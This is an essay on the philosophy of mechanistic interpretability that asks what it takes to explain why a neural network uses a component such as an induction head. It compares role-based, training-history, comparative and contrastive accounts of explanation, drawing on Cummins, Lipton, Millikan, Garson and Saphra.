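# Explaining why a neural network uses a component: counterfactual and comparative standards in mechanistic interpretability

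## What a component's role is, and what is left to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. A successful study identifies a part's role, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. This leaves open why the network uses that part for the job when some other mechanism could have done it too. Philosophers and interpretability researchers differ on whether an explanation has to answer that question, and on what an answer would look like.

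### Networks, components and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input enters as a list of numbers, and a series of layers transforms it into the output. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training program starts from random weights, runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

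$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the list of those slight changes. Gradient descent repeats this step, often many thousands of times.

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, unless engineers add a penalty on the weights, so two networks that produce the same outputs by different calculations get the same loss. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a common motive for the field is that many algorithms can do a given task, so success at the task does not reveal which one the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might do it with simple carries, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier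 transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

That network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position. Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head gives every position $j$ up to $i$ a weight $a_{ij}$, which depends on how well a "query" computed at $i$ matches a "key" computed at $j$. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output at $i$ is

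$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $V$ is a learned matrix that fixes what the head copies. The weights $a_{ij}$ settle where information comes from, and $V$ settles which information.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines a component as anything inside the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. Neurons and attention heads qualify, but many of them do several unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are weighted combinations of neurons, or directions in the space of a layer's activations. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing. A circuit is a set of connected components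 that together produce a given behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that finding the smallest such set and interpreting it are separate phases.

Researchers have no agreed way to split a neural network into components. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one, since the best split may depend on what researchers want to do with it. If they are right, any question about why a network uses "this component" depends on a choice about where one component ends and the next begins.

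### A role claim and its evidence

Suppose a language model is given the text "Marta Kowalski opened the door. An hour later, Marta". A good model gives a high probability to "Kowalski" as the next word, even if the name never occurred in its training text. An induction head can contribute much to this prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts induction heads among the cases with the strongest evidence for the field's approach.

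The role claim is that when the current word has occurred before, the head gives most of its attention to the word that followed the earlier occurrence, and raises the probability of that word. Matching the current word alone is not enough, because it would lead from the second "Marta" to the first "Marta" and not to "Kowalski". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer writes into each position a tag for the word before it. The position of "Kowalski" then carries the tag "after Marta", and the induction head matches the second "Marta" to that tag.

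Researchers can start by checking the attention weights, which should peak on the first "Kowalski". This is weak evidence on its own because attention patterns often mislead. Ablation is a stronger test. Researchers switch the head off, or replace its output with an uninformative value such as its average, and see what changes. The probability of "Kowalski" should fall, while predictions on text without repetitions should worsen only slightly. Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the model on a second text, in which Marta's surname is Lindqvist, store the head's output, and insert it into the run on the first text. If the role claim is right, the prediction should shift towards "Lindqvist".

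Patching shows which components matter for the difference between two prompts, but not which matter for what the prompts have in common. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts about capitals, one on France and one on Italy. Moving activations from the Italian prompt into the French one shows which components matter for the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", but not which ones make the answer a city.

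The best claims about a component's role rest on several kinds of evidence. Olah and colleagues offer seven for their claim that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 detects curves. They examined both synthesised images and photographs that excite the neurons, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour started. They found a curve-detecting procedure in the incoming weights and checked which later neurons use the output. Finally, they set the weights by hand to match their account, and the result behaved much like the original. They still do not rule out that the neurons occasionally respond to something else.

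For whole circuits, Sharkey and colleagues list three usual standards: faithfulness (the circuit alone behaves like the full network), minimality (it has no superfluous parts) and completeness (nothing important lies outside it). All three measure a proposed circuit against the network it came from, so a circuit could meet them perfectly without anyone having compared it with another mechanism for the same task.

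### From decodable information to organised roles

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscientists' past mistakes to separate the inferences that lead to a mechanism. Each inference needs its own evidence, as the induction head illustrates.

Researchers can start by training a probe, a small classifier that decodes some property from a network's activations. A probe might detect from the vector at the second "Marta" that the word has occurred before. This shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to remove or alter it and see later computation change accordingly.

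An ablation that lowers the probability of "Kowalski" shows that the head is causally relevant, but not what its role is. The head might copy the surname, signal that a repetition is occurring, or supply something that a different copying head needs. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches as a warning. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, whereas permanent lesions cause only a temporary deficit, because the sudden intervention also disrupts downstream circuits. They propose stating the operation the component supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should stay the same. The surname patch is a test of this kind, since a head that only signalled "repetition" would not carry "Lindqvist" across.

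We still have to explain how the roles are organised. Hu and colleagues recount an experiment on mice in which researchers silenced a motor-planning area in one hemisphere, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, its activity did not recover before the end of the delay period. The two sides were partly redundant, and either could restore the other. A list of what each side does would not have shown this. The corresponding test in the language model is to corrupt the earlier head's tags and see whether the induction head loses its target.

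Hu and colleagues do not ask in any of these principles why the network has this mechanism and not another. They want interventions that separate competing explanations, but those explanations are all accounts of what the same component does. They come closest in their last principle, which is that researchers should look for what stays constant across conditions, including networks trained from different random starting points. They cite evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out stays fairly consistent across training, task and scale while the individual components change. Such constancy narrows the options, because if every run arrives at the same algorithm, the accidents of one run are a poor explanation for it. It does not explain why the network didn't learn an alternative, but that question is outside the scope of the principles, which concern what a mechanism is.

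### Two senses of "used"

So far, "used" has meant that later computation reads a component's output and responds accordingly, a definition that doesn't refer to any alternative. Olah and colleagues call a circle detector a "client" of the curve detectors in this sense. Williams and colleagues report a similar criterion from the debate on whether language models have beliefs: for an information-carrying state to count as a belief, philosophers ask that it also drive behaviour that fits its content.

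The word "use" can also imply that there was an alternative. For example, if a house has both gas heating and electric radiators, saying that the household uses gas for heating means that it relies on gas when it could have used electricity. In this sense, a network uses a component if it relies on the component for a job that something else could have done.

Confusing the two leads to bad inferences from ablation. A second head might contribute nothing while the induction head works, then take over when researchers switch the induction head off. Such partial compensation is called self-repair. The ablation then barely lowers the score, even though on the intact run later layers read the induction head's output and the answer came through it. The small drop measures what the network could do without the head, so it doesn't show that the head was idle. A large drop shows that this network,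 as it stands, needs the head, but not whether a different network could have done the job some other way.

### Three questions in one

Olah and colleagues encountered the problem in a circuit that recognises dogs. They note that InceptionV1 could have detected a dog's head by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Instead, it learned separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other and join only at the end. The researchers were "somewhat surprised" that gradient descent could learn this. A complete description of the two pathways would not explain why the network learned them rather than a detector for any jumble of features.

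The induction head has a rival as well. A transformer could find the first "Marta", copy the number of its position to the second "Marta", and then read whatever word stands one place further on. This position look-up would yield "Kowalski" just as the tagging mechanism does. "Why does the network use tagging?" now has at least three readings:

- The run question: on this text, why did the answer come through this head and not through a backup that the network also contains?
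- The training question: why did training arrive at tagging and not at position look-up?
- The advantage question: what does tagging do better, or more cheaply, than position look-up, and under which conditions?

The run question is about one set of weights and one input. A circuit that researchers find by averaging over a task may not answer it, because Sharkey and colleagues report that such a circuit can approximate the network's average behavior well but its behavior on individual inputs badly. The training question is about how the network developed during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has mostly described the mechanisms that networks have learned, and that it is still largely unknown how and why those mechanisms form.

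Researchers often answer the advantage question in passing. In InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars, and in the next layer the car feature is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that spreading the feature this way saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. This is plausible, but to test it we would want a network that kept the dedicated car neuron, and they don't present one.

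Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Tagging might outperform position look-up on every text, yet have developed because of lucky starting weights. It might also perform worse than position look-up, but have been learned because gradient descent could reach it in small steps that each lowered the loss, while position look-up lowered the loss only once it was complete. A backup head might work as well as the main head but contribute nothing on a given run because the main head's output suppresses it.

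### Fact, foil and difference

Philosophers analyse questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", calling P the fact and Q the foil. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of a program that has classified a picture as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and wings could reasonably explain that classification, but they don't explain why the program classified it as a crow rather than a magpie, since magpies have them too. The explanation is that the bird lacks a magpie's white colouring.

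Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, identifies a why-question with three things: a topic (the fact), a contrast class (the fact together with its alternatives) and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. The contrast class can change the answer. Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple, but explaining why he ate it rather than refused it requires his motives. The relevance relation can change the answer too. "Why does the blood circulate?" can be answered with "because the heart pumps it" or "to bring oxygen to the tissues". Much of the disagreement over neural networks is about the relevance relation, with one side describing a mechanism and the other asking about a function.

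Van Fraassen also allows that a good answer can leave the fact improbable, as long as it favours the fact over its alternatives. In his example, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers one of them to 0.090 and the others much further, so it favours that outcome. By this standard, a fact about the starting weights could explain why a network learned tagging rather than position look-up, even if both were unlikely.

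In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton requires an answer to cite a causal difference, which is a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it in the case of the foil. A drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when another country with the same drought did not. India's lack of food reserves may explain that.

Lipton defends the condition against two competitors. On the first view, which Miller traces to Temple, "why P rather than Q" means only "why P and not Q", so one explains P and adds that P ruled out Q. Any explanation of why Johnson rather than Christie won a race would then also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. But high altitude could explain the first result and not the second, if Williams also runs well at altitude. David Lewis proposed instead that one cite a cause of P that would not have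 been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

The same objection applies to networks. The induction head's weights pass Lewis's test because they helped produce the answer through that head and would not have produced it through the backup. But if the backup's weights perform the same matching and copying, the induction head's weights don't explain why the network used that head instead, just as Monash's invitation doesn't explain the choice of university. An account of one component alone cannot show whether what it cites distinguishes that component from the alternative.

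The foil, then, decides what an answer has to contain:

| Question | Foil | What an answer would cite |
|---|---|---|
| Why "Kowalski" rather than "Lindqvist"? | The same network on the text with the other surname | The surname the head copied |
| Why through this head rather than the backup? | Another route through the same network, on the same text | Something that activated one head and was missing for the other |
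| Why did training produce tagging rather than position look-up? | A network that learned position look-up | A difference in starting weights, data or the course of training |
| Why does tagging give a lower loss than position look-up, if it does? | Position look-up on the same texts | A property of the texts that causes errors in one mechanism and not in the other |

Activation patching answers the question about the surnames in exactly Lipton's way, by taking two actual runs and searching for the difference between them. Ordinary circuit research is therefore already contrastive, but it uses other outputs as foils, while the later rows of the table require other mechanisms.

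Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only where both cases are actual. He has no full account of why a thermometer's mercury rose rather than fell, since there is only one thermometer and one event. A foil that is a mechanism the network never learned raises the same problem. Lipton sees an actual foil as a stand-in for the comparison we would really like to make, between a thing and itself in a world where the effect did not occur. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicians here, because they can train the network again from the same starting weights with one thing changed. But two training runs may differ in many respects by the time they end, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when several differences work together or against each other.

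### Four views of what an explanation requires

According to one view, which goes back to Robert Cummins's functional analysis, showing a component's role, meaning what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole network, is enough to explain why the network uses it. This view fits well with Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts that definition for neural networks.

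On the historical view, a component is there because training kept it for some effect it had, while its competitors lost out.

On the comparative view, a network uses a component because the component does better than a named rival mechanism under stated conditions, and an explanation has to show this advantage.

The remaining view is that researchers should compare rival explanations of the same trained network, rather than rival mechanisms, and keep the explanation that the evidence supports best.

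## The view that a role is explanation enough

On this view, researchers have explained why a network uses a component once they can say what the component contributes to the network's behaviour. For the induction head, they would only need to show that the head finds the tag "after Marta" and copies "Kowalski" from there. They wouldn't need to explain why training didn't produce position look-up, which is a separate question.

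### Cummins's functional analysis

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) analyses what a whole system can do into simpler things that its parts can do. One of his examples is an assembly line. Production is divided into tasks, each worker or machine can do one of them, and doing them in the right order makes the product. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whichever of them we cite to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, he may have a function in making only one of them.

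A function is therefore always relative to an explanation. Suppose a system $s$ can do $\psi$, and $A$ is an analysis of how. Relative to $A$, the function of a part $x$ is to do $\phi$ just in case:

- $x$ can do $\phi$ in $s$, and
- $A$ appropriately and adequately explains how $s$ can do $\psi$, partly by citing the fact that $x$ can do $\phi$.

In the running example, $s$ is the language model, $\psi$ is predicting a surname that appeared earlier, $x$ is the induction head, and $\phi$ is finding the matching tag and copying the word found there.

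The words "appropriately and adequately" have to rule out many analyses. For example, the heart's throbbing sound helps explain why the circulatory system as a whole makes a throbbing sound. This raises the question of whether making noise is the heart's function. Cummins answers that an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organisation needed to produce the result. The noise analysis does badly on all three counts, while the induction mechanism does well. Matching a tag is much simpler than predicting text and quite unlike it, and the two heads have to act in the right order. Cummins concedes that how interesting an analysis is remains a matter of degree.

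Cummins does not think that a part's function explains why the part is there, though earlier philosophers had hoped it would. Carl Hempel had examined an argument of roughly this form: the animal is in working order; it can be in working order only if its blood circulates; a heart would circulate its blood; so it has a heart. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an artificial pump would circulate the blood too. Adding the premise that only a heart could do it makes the argument valid, but that premise is false. Restricting the premise to normal circumstances doesn't help either. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, yet in normal circumstances the right kidney could do this alone. He concludes that citing a part's function never explains why that part is there instead of a functional equivalent.

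He would not accept even a valid deduction as an explanation. We can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. He thinks what a heart does is just as irrelevant to what caused it to be there. He makes an exception for artifacts. A sundial has a pointer because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow, though even then the cause is the belief, not the shadow.

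Cummins also denies that natural selection lets a structure's function explain why the structure is there. He argues that mutations change an organism's genetic plan regardless of what the new structure does, and that selection can only remove organisms whose plans are bad. This argument is much weaker for neural networks. Gradient descent changes the weights of a single network, and each change depends on how those weights affect the loss. What a component does at one step of training can therefore help cause it to still be there later. Defenders of the role view can use Cummins's account of what functions explain, but they need another reason for leaving training out.

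### Looking back, down and up

Cummins says little about what it takes for parts to be organised. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, gives an account of this from the philosophy of mechanisms. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. The volume of the gin is just the sum of the volumes of its portions, and stirring doesn't change it. Hearts and kidneys can't be swapped, because the circulatory system depends on what each part connects to, when it acts and for how long. To give a part a role in a mechanism is to say how it fits into this arrangement.

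Role claims like this can be tested. A part that acts too late, or has no route to the part it supposedly affects, cannot have the role. The tagging head, for example, has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head, and its output has to reach the keys that the induction head computes. If either were false, the account would fail, however well it fitted the attention patterns.

Craver then distinguishes three directions of explanation. Doctors look back when they trace a patient's heart disease to smoking and diet. Physiologists look down when they explain the heart's contraction by the contraction of its muscle fibres. Physiologists look up when they show how the heart's contraction helps deliver oxygen to the tissues. Earlier philosophers had recognised the first two as explanatory. Craver argues that looking up is explanatory as well, because it shows what a part is for by placing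 it in a larger mechanism. That mechanism need not serve a useful purpose, and the mechanism of a heart attack is an example of one that doesn't.

The best philosophical support for the role view is that someone who asks why the network uses the induction head may want to know what the head is for. An account of the head's role in the larger network answers that question. It would be odd to say that this account explains nothing until someone has also reconstructed the training run.

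Craver accepts that such explanations depend on a perspective, because researchers choose which behaviour of the whole they want to understand. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues in response that if functions depend on perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism. This argument is harder to avoid for neural networks, because researchers already disagree about what their parts are.

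### Trained networks as mechanisms

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this philosophy to deep learning and borrows a slogan from Bechtel and Abrahamsen, "explaining why by explaining how". Researchers break a behaviour into sub-tasks (decomposition), find the parts of the network that perform them (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their understanding (recomposition).

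Neurons are often the wrong parts to start from. Rabiza describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. From 8 billion data points, this one learned more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. A larger dictionary gives a finer set of parts, so the decomposition depends on the researchers' choice of dictionary size as well as on the network.

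Some mechanists would object that a network is not a genuine mechanism. They want every causally relevant part specified, but a network is a mathematical object that usually runs as matrix multiplication on hardware the explanation doesn't mention. Rabiza replies that an account of a network's functional organisation is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out physical details. That seems right for present purposes, because the hardware rarely helps explain why the model predicted "Kowalski".

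One of the better arguments for the role view comes from recomposition. Researchers built a curve-detecting circuit by hand to match the one in InceptionV1. The hand-built circuit has no training history, yet the same analysis explains how both detect curves. Philosophers have a similar case in the "swamp heart", a heart that formed by chance instead of evolving. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, one speaker insists that such a heart still pumps, and that denying it a function because it didn't evolve misses why we care about functions.

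### The practical argument

People who have to rely on a network mostly want to know what it will do next. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that these people need to understand how the trained system works as a whole, because nobody can test every possible input. Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms. They illustrate the need for such understanding with a failure of CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet.

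When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A method that highlights influential parts of an image would have picked out the label, but not shown why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that respond to both images and written text, which let them predict what other labels would do. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

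This diagnosis does not depend on how training produced the neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described the field similarly on the podcast AXRP in February 2023, saying that "to a first order, it's entirely about looking at the final network". He wanted to be able to understand a single saved model, even if that took great effort. But he allowed that training might be needed to explain some things, such as a component that was useful early on and stayed after a better algorithm had replaced it. He knew of no concrete example at the time, though he said he would be very surprised if there were none.

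Researchers' priorities have shifted since then, but not obviously towards studying how circuits form. Nanda now argues for "pragmatic" interpretability, which works on real models and judges progress by empirical feedback even when understanding is partial. Leo Gao defends a more ambitious programme that seeks circuits both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Neither aim requires knowing how a circuit formed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, however, treats the formation of mechanisms as a large open problem, so the 2023 description does not fit everyone who studies networks today.

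The practical argument is strong for predicting what a given model will do and for repairing it, but weaker for designing the next one. Engineers who want CLIP's successor to ignore paper labels would like to know what in the data or the training task led to neurons that respond to both words and pictures, and they can't learn that from the neurons' role.

### When does a part malfunction?

Cummins's definition has trouble accounting for malfunction. We call a heart that has stopped pumping defective because it is supposed to pump. But the definition requires that the part can do $\phi$, so a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping, and it can't be failing at a function it lacks. The definition is also too broad. CLIP's neurons contribute to its capacity to recognise phones and equally to its capacity to mistake apples for phones, so relative to an analysis of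 the mistake, their function is to produce it.

Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a notion of normal, proper function that differs from Cummins's original notion. If she is right, the trouble extends beyond people who ask about origins, because physiologists need a standard of proper working just to describe how the body operates.

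On Craver's account, we can recognise a broken kidney as a kidney by its position, shape, tissue and connections to the renal vein and artery. We then give it the role that kidneys have in the circulatory system as it generally, or preferably, works. This is harder for neural networks, because an attention head has no shape or tissue to mark it as an induction head, and a head in the same place in another training run may do something entirely different. If we can identify an induction head only by what it does, we cannot call a head that fails to do it a broken induction head. The word "preferably" also brings in somebody's preferences, which Cummins's definition doesn't mention.

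### Deployment functions and Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, includes those preferences in its definition of function. An AI system has the deployment function of doing $X$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $X$. A component has the deployment function of doing $F$ if it contributes to a deployment function of the system by doing $F$.

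The abstract attributes to Hurshman the worry that engineers can't intend anything for components they know nothing about. The reply uses the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals contribute to this by forming the plates, so forming plates was their function.

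The example distinguishes the purpose of the whole, which people's intentions determine, from each part's contribution to that purpose, which depends on how the whole works. Hurshman's worry conflates the two. By the same reasoning, if a company deploys a language model to continue documents accurately, the induction head has the deployment function of copying the surname even if nobody at the company has heard of induction heads.

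This supplies the missing standard. If people use CLIP to recognise objects, a neuron may have the function of carrying the information that a phone is present. When it fires at an apple with a label, it misrepresents the apple, and we can call this an error and not just another of its effects. Some difficulties remain:

- The definition gives a component a function only if it contributes. One that never worked has no function to fail at, unless we can identify it in some other way. An occasional failure is easier to describe, because we can compare it with the same component's usual contribution on other inputs.
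- People use the same system for conflicting purposes. If a company designs a chatbot to refuse requests for malware and a customer uses it to write malware, a component that triggers refusals serves one purpose and obstructs the other. The abstract gives no rule for choosing between them.

The abstract also argues against defining functions by training history. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers, it argues, want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve us better, so they care about what components contribute to present uses rather than the roles that training stabilised, which may differ. This is convincing about what should count as an error in a deployed model, but history could still matter for building better models, for the same reason it would matter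 to CLIP's designers.

### Why this part and not another

A role analysis can cover alternatives as long as they are inside the network. Rabiza argues that mechanistic explanations support counterfactual claims, since researchers can alter an input or ablate a part and predict what would change. If they analyse the induction head together with its backup, they may find that the head's output suppresses the backup. That would explain why the answer came through the induction head rather than the backup on this text. An analysis of the induction head alone would not reveal the suppression.

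Position look-up, by contrast, has no role in this network to analyse, because the network never learned it. Deployment functions do not explain why this network has tagging, because both mechanisms can serve the same purpose. If another network used position look-up to predict surnames, and people deployed it for that purpose, its look-up heads would have a deployment function too.

The Roman concrete example has the same gap. If another mineral would have formed equally tough plates, the Romans' wish for durable harbours doesn't explain why they used one mineral rather than the other, and they had no beliefs about plates that could explain it. Perhaps builders tried several recipes and kept the one whose walls lasted. That would be a good explanation, but it relies on a history of selection, which deployment functions were meant to do without. An engineer could test both kinds of concrete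 in the sea to learn whether the Roman mineral had any advantage, but the test wouldn't show how it came to be in the recipe.

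## The view that training history explains why a component is there

Defenders of the historical view explain a component of a neural network by what it did that caused training to preserve it. On their account, a model has an induction head because, earlier in training, when a word was repeated, copying what had followed it before lowered the loss.

### Wright, Millikan and Garson on function

The philosopher Larry Wright put the general idea into a formula in 1973. The function of $X$ is $Z$ just in case:

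- $Z$ is a consequence of $X$'s being there, and
- $X$ is there because it does $Z$.

Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. Wright's account excludes the noise directly, since it requires that a part be there because it performs its function. Cummins had to rank analyses by how interesting they were to keep the noise from counting as a function. Wright's requirement also means that a part's function explains why the part exists, which Cummins thought no function could do.

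The formula seems to let an effect bring about its own cause. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) illustrate the puzzle with chlorophyll in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. Plants need chlorophyll before they can produce energy with it, so it is unclear how energy production can explain why chlorophyll exists. Ruth Millikan answered in the 1980s that the explanation refers to earlier members of the same kind. On her account, the proper function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that helped bring about later hearts. This selected-effects theory of function handles malfunction well, because a heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping if its ancestors pumped.

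Millikan's appeal to reproduction also deals with a counterexample to Wright from Christopher Boorse. A scientist notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, yet releasing gas is not its function. A similar case can arise in neural networks, many of which have neurons that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If the sum is negative on every training example, the neuron never affects the loss, so the gradient for its weights is zero and gradient descent does not change them. The neuron keeps its weights because it outputs zero, so by Wright's formula its function would be to output zero.

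Requiring reproduction rules out both cases, since neither the break nor the neuron has descendants, but it also rules out induction heads. Justin Garson removed the requirement in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2017). He defines a part's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. One of his examples is the developing brain, which grows many more synapses than it keeps. Synapses have no offspring, but according to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, those that tend to fire together survive and others disappear.

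Garson's theory is therefore comparative. A part can be useful and still have no selected-effect function if there was nothing less useful for it to displace. García-Valdecasas and Deacon similarly argue that showing that a trait contributes to fitness does not explain why the trait is common, because selection requires differences in fitness. An ablation that raises the loss shows that an induction head is useful, but to give the head a function on Garson's theory, we also need to know what it was competing with.

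Outlasting something else isn't enough to give a thing a function either. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, and nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson replies that the rocks don't form a population, because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting. A soft rock would wear away just as quickly with no hard rocks nearby, whereas a losing synapse might have survived without the winner.

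### Saphra's argument for studying training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, takes a similar view. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises methods that examine only the finished network. She compares the explanations they produce to just-so stories such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots", which give a trait a purpose with no evidence of how it arose. She also notes that Europeans believed for centuries that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable. It would have been hard to see that the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved.

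According to Saphra, a structure that looks important in a finished network can be a leftover, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it, and they show more linguistic patterns later. A structure that helped with the early predictions might remain after it stops being useful. Other structures may be side effects that never helped, like the large share of our DNA that doesn't affect our bodies.

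Leftover traits are also a problem for selected-effects theorists. Selection once maintained wings in the ostrich's ancestors because they enabled flight, so a theory that includes selection from that long ago implies that the function of ostrich wings is flying. Philosophers of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths avoid this by restricting the relevant history to more recent selection. Godfrey-Smith counts only effects that explain why a trait has persisted recently. Griffiths counts only selection during the last period long enough for the trait to have regressed if it had contributed nothing.

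Griffiths's test applies to networks when engineers add a penalty on large weights. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies a weight by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ and then adds the update from the loss. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, a weight that makes no difference to the loss halves in about 6,900 steps. A component that keeps its strength for 50,000 steps has therefore probably been useful during that time. Without a penalty, a useless component can stay indefinitely, so its survival is very weak evidence that it is useful.

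Saphra gives an example from her own research. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which handled new inputs differently. The runs might have become trapped in different regions of the loss surface, or the models in the worse cluster might have been slower and still moving towards the better one. The researchers couldn't tell which from the finished models, so they looked at checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of it as training went on, which showed that they were trapped, but some other models did move to the better cluster.

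She restated the argument in 2025, in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She said that most of her colleagues try to find out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Her example is a set of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, even though their strong response suggests that the classifier needs them.

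Asked why ablating the finished model isn't enough, she said that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so switching it off can damage the model's French even if the neuron doesn't have the role in French that researchers imagine. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should tend to appear together in training, as her group observed with one attention structure and certain grammatical skills.

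Much of this is advice about evidence, which a defender of the role view can accept. Examining several checkpoints may show that a role claim is wrong, just as a better ablation may. Saphra accepts that researchers can establish simple claims, such as which property a neuron responds to, from the finished model alone. She also accepts that watching training can't replace interventions. When an ability appears right after a structure, some third change might have caused the ability.

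The cat neurons are better support for the historical view in general. If the classifier does better without them, it can't have them because they improve its performance, so the explanation has to come from training. Training can't have kept them for improving the finished classifier either, but they may have helped early on or developed alongside something else that helped. Historical explanations cover more than selected effects, then, and they can also turn into just-so stories. García-Valdecasas and Deacon recall that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists for treating every inherited trait as an adaptation. Saying that training kept a head because it lowered the loss is the same kind of assumption until someone has checked.

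### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Philosophers have a further reason to be interested in training. *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (Hurshman, 2024) raises the worry that engineers are ignorant of a network's components. If components can't get their functions from engineers' intentions about them, training history is an obvious alternative source. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* prefers functions based on deployment, but concedes that functions based on training would also let us say that a component malfunctions or misrepresents something.

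The difficulty is that training doesn't look much like natural selection. Gradient descent adjusts one set of weights rather than producing many variant networks and discarding the worst, and its changes to the weights aren't random. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers the lack of randomness and concludes that counting a biased search as cumulative selection does little harm. That may be right, but gradient descent still has no population of networks to select from.

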